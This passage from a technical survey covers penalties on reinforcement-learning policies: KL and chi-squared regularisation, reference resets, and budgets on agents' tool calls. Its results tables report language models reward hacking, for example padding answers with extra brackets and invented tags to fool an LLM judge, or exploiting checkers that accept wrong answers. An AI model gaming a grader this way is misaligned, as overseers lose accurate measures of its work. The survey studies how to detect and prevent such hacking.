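Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities, which the policy network outputs directly. The researchers trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's. They used its output to estimate the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures and added a penalty based on that estimate to the reward. They alternated between training the discriminator and training the policy.

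### Why chi-squared is stricter than KL

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, and a quantiliser limits the largest ratio. These stricter measures matter most when the new policy often does something that the reference almost never does.

Suppose a new policy takes some action 10% of the time. If the reference takes it once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is 0.37 and √χ² is 3.1. If the reference takes it once in a million times, the KL divergence rises to only 1.06, while √χ² rises to 100. A language model trained with a KL penalty can therefore produce a lot of nonsense before the penalty outweighs the proxy reward.

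*Correlated Proxies* tested both measures in five environments, including traffic and insulin. In the third, a simulated pandemic, an agent set lockdown rules using a proxy reward that left out political costs. In the fourth, a language model learned from a small reward model, while a larger one served as the true reward. In the fifth, a small gridworld, a robot watered tomatoes but also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appeared watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Traffic and glucose are in thousands, and higher is better in every column.

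| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 | – |
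| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its base policy, often much worse. With a chi-squared penalty on occupancy, agents beat the base policy in every environment. They achieved about 85% of the possible gain over it in traffic and glucose but only 11% in the pandemic, so avoiding reward hacking does not guarantee a good policy. With a KL penalty on action probabilities, agents did practically the same as the base policy in the pandemic and slightly worse in glucose.

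The evidence for regularising occupancy rather than actions is stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared rather than KL divergence. In the language-model test, results under the two divergences differed by 0.13, while results under KL varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.27. A variant that applied KL to states alone had a median of −1.34 in the traffic test but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have done far worse than the median.

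These results also use the best weight for each method, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of weights, so a poor guess matters less with them.

### Is the penalty just early stopping?

The best-known evidence against the KL penalty concerns *overoptimisation*, in which training first raises the true reward and then lowers it while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this using a large "gold" reward model to stand in for the true reward and smaller models as proxies. They found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It stopped the policy sooner, but at a given distance from the original model, the gold score was no better than without a penalty.

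Later experiments show more benefit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used a reward model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. All runs used early stopping. The model's answers beat reference answers 27.6% of the time with a KL penalty and 21.7% without one, so here the penalty improved results beyond what early stopping achieved alone.

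The same researchers tested school mathematics with two kinds of reward, one from an exact check of the answer and the other from a small language model acting as judge. They also tried *gradient regularisation*, which penalises the size of the reward's gradient instead of distance from a reference. The first three rows below give win rates for following instructions, and the rest give accuracy on the mathematics test.

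| Reward used in training | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
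| Exact check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

In the judge experiment, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when it was trained without a penalty. In the smaller model's runs, the researchers saw answers fill with extra brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge. The KL penalty prevented the worst of this. With the exact check, which is much harder to fool, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and did not improve the larger model's. This is consistent with many developers dropping the penalty for tasks with exact checks, but it gives little reason to drop it when a model does the grading.

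### Flat rewards and moving references

Gradient regularisation rests on the idea that exploits are often fragile. A wrong answer with one peculiar arrangement of brackets may get top marks from a judge, while almost the same answer gets none. The proxy reward then has a sharp peak, and small changes to the policy's parameters θ lower it steeply. A correct answer should keep its score when its wording changes slightly. Ackermann and colleagues therefore maximise

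J(θ) − γ ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ is here the weight on the squared size of its gradient. They estimate the extra term by computing the gradient twice, at the current parameters and at slightly shifted ones. In one of their set-ups this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds anyway.

The idea may also explain the effect of *reference resets*, which periodically move the reference policy to the current policy. Resets can do more than lower the effective weight from β to β/k over k rounds. Ackermann and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and tried many fixed values of β, none of which matched the gold score achieved with resets. In the main comparison, the model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% of the time with a well-tuned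 fixed reference policy.

The formula describes the best possible policy, whereas resets seem to change the path training takes. After each reset, the gradient grew as the reward climbed, then shrank once the reward levelled off. The reward model's errors on the policy's current answers shrank along with the gradient, so the next round began with a more accurate reward. Lowering β alone does not produce these plateaus.

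Resets are less dependable than that one result suggests. They beat a fixed reference in three of four summarisation tests but only one of three instruction-following tests. The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions, which language models do not have. A reward can also be flat but wrong, as when a judge gives every answer full marks and the gradient is zero everywhere.

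### When rare errors are enormous

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward occasionally contains a huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases.

They choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all answers whose error exceeds t to c/t, for some constant c, scaling down all other answers to compensate. Since each chosen answer has an error of at least t, these answers together add at least c to the average proxy reward. As t grows, the policy changes on an ever smaller share of answers and the KL divergence falls to zero.

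For example, suppose every error is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The reference's average error is then 1.5. With c = 10, the new policies look like this:

| Threshold t | Reference's chance of exceeding t | New chance | Average error | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 16.3 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

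In the last row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 come from the same distribution as before, so the true reward hardly changes, but the proxy reward rises by 15 with almost no KL penalty. If errors exceeded t with probability e⁻ᵗ instead, a similar gain in proxy reward would require a KL divergence of about 10, however high the threshold.

Measuring KL on occupancy does not help, as Kwa and colleagues point out. The last column shows that a chi-squared penalty would block these particular policies, but it also fails if the tail is heavy enough. For example, when errors exceed t with probability 1/t¹·⁵, their variance is infinite and the same construction drives χ² to zero. This does not contradict the theorem in *Correlated Proxies*, which applies only when the proxy has a finite standard deviation.

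Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two public reward models, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed when the texts came from a chat model. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference policy and gained less than 0.03 in average reward. The search could not cover all possible texts, so it cannot exclude rarer and larger errors. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, cannot have heavy tails.

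Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward keeps rising as β falls if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of true quality, but real errors probably depend on quality. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, and mediocre answers receive a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting answers with ever higher proxy scores eventually yields almost only mediocre answers with lucky errors, and their average quality is 0. Kwa and colleagues think that some kind of dependence between error and quality explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw overoptimisation.

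### When the reference does not know what people would do

In most language models, the reference policy is only a prediction of what a person would write. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that this leaves room for bad behaviour in novel situations. If a good predictor was trained on nothing similar, its predictions should be uncertain, so it gives some probability to many actions that a trusted person would never take.

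A KL penalty is then too small to deter those actions. If the predictor gives a harmful action a probability of one in a thousand, always taking it adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the divergence. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.07, well below a reward of 1. An agent that can choose where to go may have a reason to seek out unfamiliar situations, because the reference constrains it less there. The quantiliser's bound has the same weakness, because it is a multiple of the harm the reference would do, and a predictor used as the reference may do more harm than the person it imitates.

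### A good weight may not exist

Designers hope to find a penalty weight low enough to permit real improvement over the reference policy but high enough to prevent reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests whether such a weight exists in four gridworlds.

They compared three policies in each. The *frozen* policy was trained in a safe version of the world with no exploit, and served as the reference. The *hacking* policy was trained on the flawed reward, and the *intended* policy on the true one. Each policy's score was its return under the flawed reward minus λ times its occupancy distance from the frozen policy. A workable λ must give the intended policy the highest score.

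Suppose the intended policy earns 5 more than the frozen one at a distance of 2 from the reference, and the hacking policy earns 20 more than the frozen one at a distance of 4. With the penalty, the intended policy scores higher than the frozen one only if the weight λ is below 5/2 = 2.5, and higher than the hacking policy only if λ is above (20 − 5)/(4 − 2) = 7.5, so no weight works. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 10, the lower limit would fall to about 1.9, and any weight between 1.9 and 2.5 would work. The penalty can make the intended policy score highest only if hacking takes the agent much further from the reference than good behaviour does.

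The researchers ran the check on ten sets of trained policies per world. They turned each set's estimated action values into policies in two ways: *softmax*, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and *ε-greedy*, which takes the highest-valued action but acts at random 5% of the time. The table gives the share of sets for which at least one weight worked.

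| Policies | Distance | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No KL weight worked for tomato watering or for rocks and diamonds. Chi-squared did better in two worlds with ε-greedy policies but never worked for rocks and diamonds. In that world, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10, while a diamond earns 1. The exploit is so rewarding that a penalty strong enough to prevent it also prevents the move from the frozen policy to the intended one.

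This test ranks three fixed policies without training any. Training might find a fourth policy that improves on the frozen one without hacking, as happened in *Correlated Proxies* on a somewhat different version of the tomato gridworld. Training might also miss the intended policy even when a workable penalty weight exists. The results are evidence that a penalty often cannot select the best intended behaviour, and weaker evidence that it cannot help at all.

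Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's experience instead. When a new experience has an unexpected reward, their method trains two copies of the agent, one with it and one without. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the return predicted by the agent's current estimates. Agents trained this way came close to the intended policy in all four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. The method needs some initial data without hacking, and the filter fails if the agent's estimates already favour the exploit.

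### A limit on distance does not set a direction

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) gives a more general bound on how much a policy's rate of hacking can change under a KL penalty. The checker in their setting gives 1 or 0 and sometimes accepts wrong answers, called hacks. If training follows the exact gradient from the reference policy, the KL divergence K never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the share of the reference's answers that the checker accepts and β is the penalty's weight. The probability of a hack can then change by at most √(K/2).

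This limit holds, but it is loose at the penalty weights people use. Suppose the checker accepts half of the reference's answers. Guaranteeing that the share of hacks rises by at most 10 percentage points then requires K to be at most 0.02, and therefore a penalty weight β of at least 25. The first *DeepSeek-R1* model used a β of 0.001.

The bound also applies equally to increases and decreases in hacking, which the penalty does not distinguish. Suppose the checker accepts exactly the same answers in two worlds, but the accepted answers that are correct in one are wrong in the other, and vice versa. The rewards, the KL penalty and every training update are identical in both worlds, so an update that makes hacks rarer in one makes correct answers rarer in the other. No method that uses only the policy, the reference and the checker's verdicts can guarantee in both worlds that hacks become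 rarer without correct answers becoming rarer too. Gradient regularisation has the same limitation, and in one of Moya and colleagues' small experiments hacks became more common under it.

The argument rules out a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of errors, but a penalty may still work on a particular task. If people have checked that the reference policy rarely hacks, they have already excluded many of those patterns. A tight penalty then keeps hacks rare, for the same reason that a quantiliser does.

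Extra information about which answers are correct can prevent more reward hacking. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite strings of digits, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They then audited accepted answers and adjusted each update to make the known hacks less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the final answers were correct, and when they audited a quarter of them, 95.2% were.

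For image generators, *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the training reward with two other reward models and applies the KL penalty only to images that the training reward ranks much higher than the other two do. Penalising roughly the 10% of images with the largest gap was enough to prevent reward hacking, and the policy could depart freely from the reference on the rest. This helps only if the other two models do not share the training reward's errors.

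A reference policy that is too poor to imitate can still help people find errors in the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect preferences between its runs and those of a policy trained on the proxy reward. Their method uses these preferences to learn a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the proxy rewarded too highly, and then retrains the policy. In tests with simulated preferences, it did at least as well as the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, with far fewer comparisons.

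## How are redundant actions and tool calls penalised?

A penalty on actions does not require a reference policy. The designer only has to decide which actions to penalise and by how much, but neither decision is simple.

### What makes an action redundant

*LAMB*, which supplied the earlier definition of a redundant action, divides such actions into five categories.

| Category | What the agent does | Example |
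|---|---|---|
| Re-observation | Looks up a fact it has already seen | Searching a cupboard it has already found empty |
| Unnecessary search | Keeps exploring after finding the target | Opening more cupboards with the mug in view |
| Unnecessary manipulation | Changes something irrelevant or undoes progress | Removing an item from its correct place |
| Failed retry | Tries again without fixing the cause of failure | Pulling at a locked door without fetching the key |
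| Repeated operation | Re-applies an effect that still holds | Reheating hot food |

Repeated commands are not always redundant. An agent that needs two objects has to pick something up twice, and mining or waiting can take many identical steps. It also makes sense to look again after something has changed, or to retry a locked door after finding the key. An agent can search unnecessarily without ever repeating a command.

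Some redundancy comes from poor memory. *LAMB* compares two agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. One stores its memory as vectors, and the other, PABU, keeps a written summary. Redundant actions made up 16.4% of the vector-memory agent's actions and 34.1% of PABU's. Failed retries alone made up 20% of PABU's actions and none of the vector-memory agent's. The paper attributes this to written summaries usually recording an action but often losing whether it failed or why. The vector-memory agent was trained without a penalty on redundancy. If an agent cannot remember that an action failed, a penalty may teach it to act less without teaching it which actions to avoid.

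An agent can also have a lower redundancy rate than another and still complete fewer tasks. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, PABU had a redundancy rate of 4.7% and completed 61.5% of the tasks, while the vector-memory agent had a rate of 9.5% and completed 83.5%.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, use "redundant" differently. They call two actions redundant if both lead to the same next state, even if either would be useful. These duplicates distort the entropy bonus, which treats each copy as a separate action. In one test, an agent had to cross four rooms from the bottom right to the top left, with extra copies of "right" in its action set. With 35 copies and one action for each other direction, an agent that chooses uniformly goes right 92% of the time. As the number of copies grew, an agent with the usual entropy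 bonus stopped reaching the goal. Baram and colleagues instead reward variety in the next state, so that all the copies count as one action.

### Effort and smoothness in robots

In robotics, the usual penalty is on effort. Standard simulated walking and running tasks subtract a multiple of the sum of the squared motor commands from the reward at every step. For HalfCheetah, one of the robots in the offline experiments above, the multiple is 0.1. Its six joints take commands between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.6 per step, or 600 over a run of 1,000 steps. The better policies in those experiments earned returns of about 6,000, so the penalty discourages needless force without interfering much with the task.

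Squared effort is the same for a motor that pushes steadily at full power and one that switches between full forward and full reverse at every step. Rapid switching wastes power and wears out the machine. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore penalise changes in the action. Their method, CAPS, maximises

J − λ_T D(π(sₜ), π(sₜ₊₁)) − λ_S D(π(s), π(s̃))

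where J is the ordinary objective, D is the distance between two actions, π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and s̃ is a state close to s. The λ_T term penalises abrupt changes from one step to the next. The λ_S term penalises a policy that reacts strongly to tiny differences in its input, such as sensor noise. Both terms depend directly on the network's output, so the trainer can differentiate them. On a real quadrotor drone, smoother control reduced power consumption by almost 80%.

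Too much smoothing prevents a robot from making the movements its task requires. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead penalises changes in the rate at which commands change. The λ_T term is the same for commands of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 as for commands of 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, because both sequences change by 0.2 at each step. The newer penalty is zero for the steady rise and large for the zigzag. In two path-following tests, CAPS had the least fluctuation, but its average rewards were −18.6 and −20.7, compared with −14.3 and −14.2 for the newer method.

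### Asking for fewer calls

The designer also has to consider how useful each tool call is. The simplest approach is to prompt the model to make fewer calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that this removes useful calls along with useless ones, and that accuracy falls much more per saved call on hard tasks than on easy ones. When a 14-billion-parameter model reasoned before each decision, the loss on easy tasks fell from 14.9 points per saved call to 6.6, but on hard tasks it was still 34.7. The same instruction lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because the model described its planned calls but never made them.

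Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the prompt of a 9-billion-parameter model. The model's success rate on GAIA fell from 40.2% to 35.4%, and it made slightly more calls than before.

### Flat prices and budgets

In theory, any positive penalty per call is enough to remove calls that add nothing. In practice, a very small penalty is hard to detect against the variation in reward between right and wrong answers, so designers raise it, and the agent may then give up useful calls too. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act Wisely* that any method that combines the task reward and the tool penalty into a single reward faces this dilemma.

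One response is to make calls free up to a budget. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, train agents on tasks with a known list of correct calls. Part of the reward is the share of that list that the agent completes. Extra calls can raise this share but never lower it, which encourages the agent to make too many. The researchers therefore set a budget B of m + ⌈m/2⌉ calls for a task that needs m, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and subtract

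0.15 × 0.5 × max(0, n − B) / B

if the agent makes n calls. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six. An agent that makes ten calls loses 0.05.

The slack in the budget was essential. The table gives scores on three tool-use tests for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with different versions of the penalty.

| Penalty | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with 50% slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
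| Budget with no slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

A penalty without slack scored worse than no penalty on two of the three tests. An agent often has to look something up before it can act, and a budget with no slack penalises it for doing so. These scores measure task performance, not how many calls each version saved.

### Penalising observations the agent has already seen

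A designer can detect some kinds of waste without a list of correct calls. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise a step if the environment's reply exactly matches an earlier reply in the same run. Each repeat subtracts 1/40 of the reward for success, so 40 repeats cancel it.

This rule also discourages impossible actions. If the environment returns the same message whenever an action fails, every failure after the first incurs the penalty, whichever action the agent tried. The agent cannot avoid the penalty by rewording its commands, because it does not control the reply.

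Dupty and colleagues trained two agents for 100 steps under identical settings, except that only one received the penalty. The table shows how both agents behaved in ALFWorld scenes they had not seen in training.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Distinct locations visited per run | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Runs in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
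| Impossible actions per run, after the first | 10.12 | 5.09 |

The agent with the penalty also completed more tasks. It explored more widely because it was penalised for revisiting the same places but not for going to new ones.

Exact matching suits ALFWorld, whose replies come from a fixed set of templates. There, 11.5% of the agent's actions were repetitive, compared with 45.3% for a rival method without the penalty. The benefit was much smaller in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the rates were 40.8% and 43.3%. On the open web, a reworded search can avoid the penalty by returning almost the same results in slightly different text. The rule can also penalise a sensible check, such as looking again at a door that someone might have opened and finding it still shut.

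*TACO* (2026) rewards a tool call according to its effect on the answer. The agent answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the call earns the score just after it minus the score just before it. A call that corrects a wrong answer earns 2, one that makes a correct answer wrong earns −2, and one that leaves the score unchanged earns 0. This separates helpful calls from useless ones without a call budget, but it gives no credit for a call that confirms a correct answer.

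### Multiplying correctness by efficiency

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, multiply the score for a correct answer by a factor for efficient tool use, so a wrong answer earns nothing however few calls the agent makes. They report that their method, OTC-PO, cuts tool calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy.

When used with GRPO, OTC-PO compares each attempt with the correct attempt in its group that made the fewest tool calls. If the correct attempts at a question take 3, 7 and 15 calls, the standard is 3. As training shortens the attempts, the standard may fall to 2. If the policy then guesses the answer correctly without making any calls, the standard becomes 0, and every attempt that searched is treated as wasteful, including those that found good evidence.

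Wang and colleagues also report that "tool productivity", which is accuracy divided by the average number of calls, rose by up to 215.4%. This measure can rise while accuracy falls. In a comparison in *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026), OTC-PO reduced calls on AIME 2025 from 2.3 to 1.1 per problem and accuracy from 23.3% to 20.0%, yet productivity rose by 80%. The accuracy loss is only one problem in 30, but productivity would have risen even after a much larger loss.

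### A budget fixed before training

Ye and colleagues designed CARE-PO to avoid a moving standard. They began with the diagnosis of 221 runs described earlier. Of the 183 runs with removable calls, 166 contained calls that brought no new information, and 42% of those 166 ended in a wrong answer. Repeated calls appeared in 116 runs, 68% of which ended in a wrong answer. In 76 runs the agent saw a useful lead and did not follow it, and 74% of these ended in a wrong answer. Hard questions may cause both this behaviour and the errors, so the figures do not prove that one caused the other. They do give a reason to penalise repeated calls and missed leads more heavily than calls in general.

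Ye and colleagues then set a budget for each training task. They took a successful run from an existing data set and had a language model reduce it to the shortest chain of essential steps, whose length became the budget B. The model also listed the pieces of evidence that the chain needed, and a second prompt checked that the budget was achievable. The original runs averaged 10.5 calls, while the budgets ranged from 3 to 5 and stayed fixed throughout training.

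The cost of an attempt is then

u = (calls + repeated calls) / B + (1 − coverage)

where coverage is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found. A repeated call counts twice, and missing half the evidence costs as much as spending half a budget. The reward is

R = V × [ 1 + 0.5 tanh( k(1 − u) ) ]

V is 1 for a successful attempt and b × coverage for a failed one, where b sets the partial credit. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero, so the factor in brackets stays between 0.5 and 1.5 and changes fastest when the agent has used exactly its budget. The number k sets how steep this change is.

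At that point, one more call lowers the factor by about 0.5k/B. With k = 1, this is 0.17 for a budget of 3 and 0.05 for a budget of 10. The exact amounts are slightly lower because the curve flattens. The table gives them for the three values of k that CARE-PO uses. (The budget of 10 is for illustration, since none of the training tasks had one that large.)

| Effort setting | k | Cost of one extra call, B = 3 | Cost of one extra call, B = 10 |
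|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.074 |
| No tag | 1 | 0.16 | 0.050 |
| High | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.033 |

The effort setting is a tag in the prompt. With the low tag, the model is meant to stop as soon as it has enough evidence. With the high tag, it may make extra calls that are likely to help. During training, 40% of attempts carry the low tag, 40% the high tag and 20% neither. The high setting also gives more partial credit for evidence found in a failed attempt. The user can therefore choose either setting with the same trained model.

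With partial credit, a failure that uses few calls could earn more than a success that uses many. A failure earns at most 1.5b and a success at least 0.5, so every failure earns less than every success if b is less than 1/3. Ye and colleagues set b to 0.30 at the high setting, which limits a failure to 0.45. A flat penalty on calls can break this order, as in the earlier example where a correct answer earned less than a wrong guess with no calls.

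CARE-PO still trades some correctness for fewer calls, because the order applies to individual attempts and an agent has to choose without knowing whether it will succeed. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success if it stops at its budget and a 60% chance if it uses twice that budget. With no tag, a success earns a reward of 1 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. Leaving partial credit aside, the expected rewards are 0.40 and 0.37, so the agent does better by stopping at its budget.

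The coverage term lowers the reward for lucky guesses. A correct answer with no calls and no evidence has a penalty of u = 1 and receives a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer that used the full budget and found all the evidence. A correct answer that found all the evidence in two calls out of a budget of three receives 1.16.

### What CARE-PO saved

Ye and colleagues tested models of three sizes on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. Each figure below is the average of three runs.

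| Model | Version | Success | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Before training | 27.5% | 8.27 |
| | OTC-PO | 28.1% | 4.14 |
| | CARE-PO, low | 31.9% | 5.01 |
| | CARE-PO, high | 31.9% | 7.60 |
| 9 billion | Before training | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| | OTC-PO | 40.6% | 5.01 |
| | CARE-PO, low | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| | CARE-PO, high | 43.8% | 4.44 |
| 27 billion | Before training | 51.3% | 10.66 |
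| | OTC-PO | 52.1% | 5.57 |
| | CARE-PO, low | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| | CARE-PO, high | 54.7% | 6.12 |

On GAIA, making fewer calls did not reduce the number of correct answers. Computation fell by a larger percentage than calls did. At the low setting, the 9-billion-parameter model made 59% fewer calls and processed 67% less text.

The effort tag reliably changed the number of calls, but the extra calls at high effort raised the success rate only at 9 billion parameters. At 4 billion, low and high effort had the same success rate, and at 27 billion, low effort did better.

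More than half of the 9-billion-parameter model's reduction in calls came from runs that had previously hit the limit of 20. Almost all of these runs had ended in wrong answers, and the share of runs hitting the limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4% at the low setting. The model also made 57.5% fewer calls on the 37 questions it answered correctly in every run before and after training, so the reduction did not come only from stopping earlier on questions it could not answer.

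Some useful calls were also removed. The judge classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats and 20% as uninformative, but 21% as necessary. The harm is clearer on four other question sets, where most questions need only two facts and there are fewer wasted calls to remove. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse on all four at both settings. For example, its success rate on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at the low setting and 70.4% at the high one. The 27-billion-parameter model showed no significant loss on any of the four. The 9-billion-parameter model had also cut its calls the most, to 23% of the original number at the low setting, compared with 35% for the larger model.

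### Why agents stop using tools altogether

When Ye and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model with OTC-PO, its tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300. The table's OTC-PO figures for that model come from an earlier checkpoint. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, the model trained with OTC-PO again stopped making calls and its success rate on the training tasks fell, while with CARE-PO it settled at about three calls. The two smaller models did not collapse under OTC-PO. Ye and colleagues wrote their own version of OTC-PO from its published description, so the original code might behave differently.

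Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a strong penalty early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned to use them. Suppose an untrained agent answers 30% of questions correctly without tools and 35% with three calls, but could reach 70% with three calls after practice. With a reward of 1 per correct answer and a penalty of 0.05 per call, using tools initially gives an average reward of 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, less than the 0.30 for not using them. After practice, it would give 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. A penalty that is reasonable for a trained agent therefore stops the untrained one from getting that practice.

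Once an agent has stopped calling tools, it rarely gets a chance to start again. If it uses a tool in one attempt in 1,000, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no tool use, and GRPO has nothing to compare. A KL penalty gives little help. Let p be the probability of using a tool and Δ the average reward for using one minus the average reward for not using one. The update to the log-odds of using a tool is proportional to

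p(1 − p) × [ Δ − β log( odds / reference odds ) ]

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the pull towards the reference policy. It falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.001 when p is 0.001, which makes both about 250 times weaker.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) studies the same trap in models that can decline to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and declining scores 0. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is right more than λ/(1 + λ) of the time, which is half the time at λ = 1. In the paper's experiments, models came to decline every question when their average accuracy was below such a threshold, but not when it was above.

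### Penalties that wait until the agent is competent

The simplest remedy is to train without a penalty first and add it later. Abdelaziz and colleagues instead keep the weight on their efficiency penalty small throughout training, partly to avoid suppressing exploration early on.

Chen and colleagues let the penalty grow separately for each question. If a share d of the attempts at a question fail, they multiply the reward of each attempt by

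d + (1 − d) exp( −(c − c_min) )

where c is its number of calls and c_min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt. Consider an attempt with two calls more than the minimum. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, it keeps 89% of its reward. If 14 are correct, it keeps only 24%. The agent can therefore use tools freely on a question until it answers that question reliably.

They also forbid tools in at least 2 of the 16 attempts to test whether the model can answer without them. This gives better evidence than waiting for the model to skip tools by chance, which it rarely does. The standard c_min still changes as the policy changes, as in OTC-PO, but it has little effect on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

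When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from their method, a 7-billion-parameter model made more tool calls on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Its calls rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question, and its score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. On mathematics, the number of calls hardly changed, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points. In separate tests of penalty strength, a moderate penalty helped, but a very strong one reduced accuracy.

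Fang and Sun set a stricter condition, penalising calls only when the answer is correct and more than 20% of the attempts at the question succeed. They also limit the size of the penalty after GRPO has rescaled it. Suppose four attempts are all correct and make 0, 1, 1 and 2 calls. If every call carries the same penalty, whatever its size, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then discourages the correct answer with two calls almost as strongly as it discouraged the wrong answer in the earlier group of four, which had an advantage of −1.73. The penalty is meant to discourage extra calls, but so large an update can make training unstable. Fang and Sun calculate separate advantages for correctness and efficiency, and keep the efficiency advantage slightly smaller than the correctness advantage. When every attempt is correct, the correctness advantage is zero, so they limit the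 efficiency advantage to a small fixed amount.

With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model reduced its calls on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the much harder AIME 2024, it still made 1.45 calls per problem, down from 2.02, and its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. Its accuracy fell by 2.4 points on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition.

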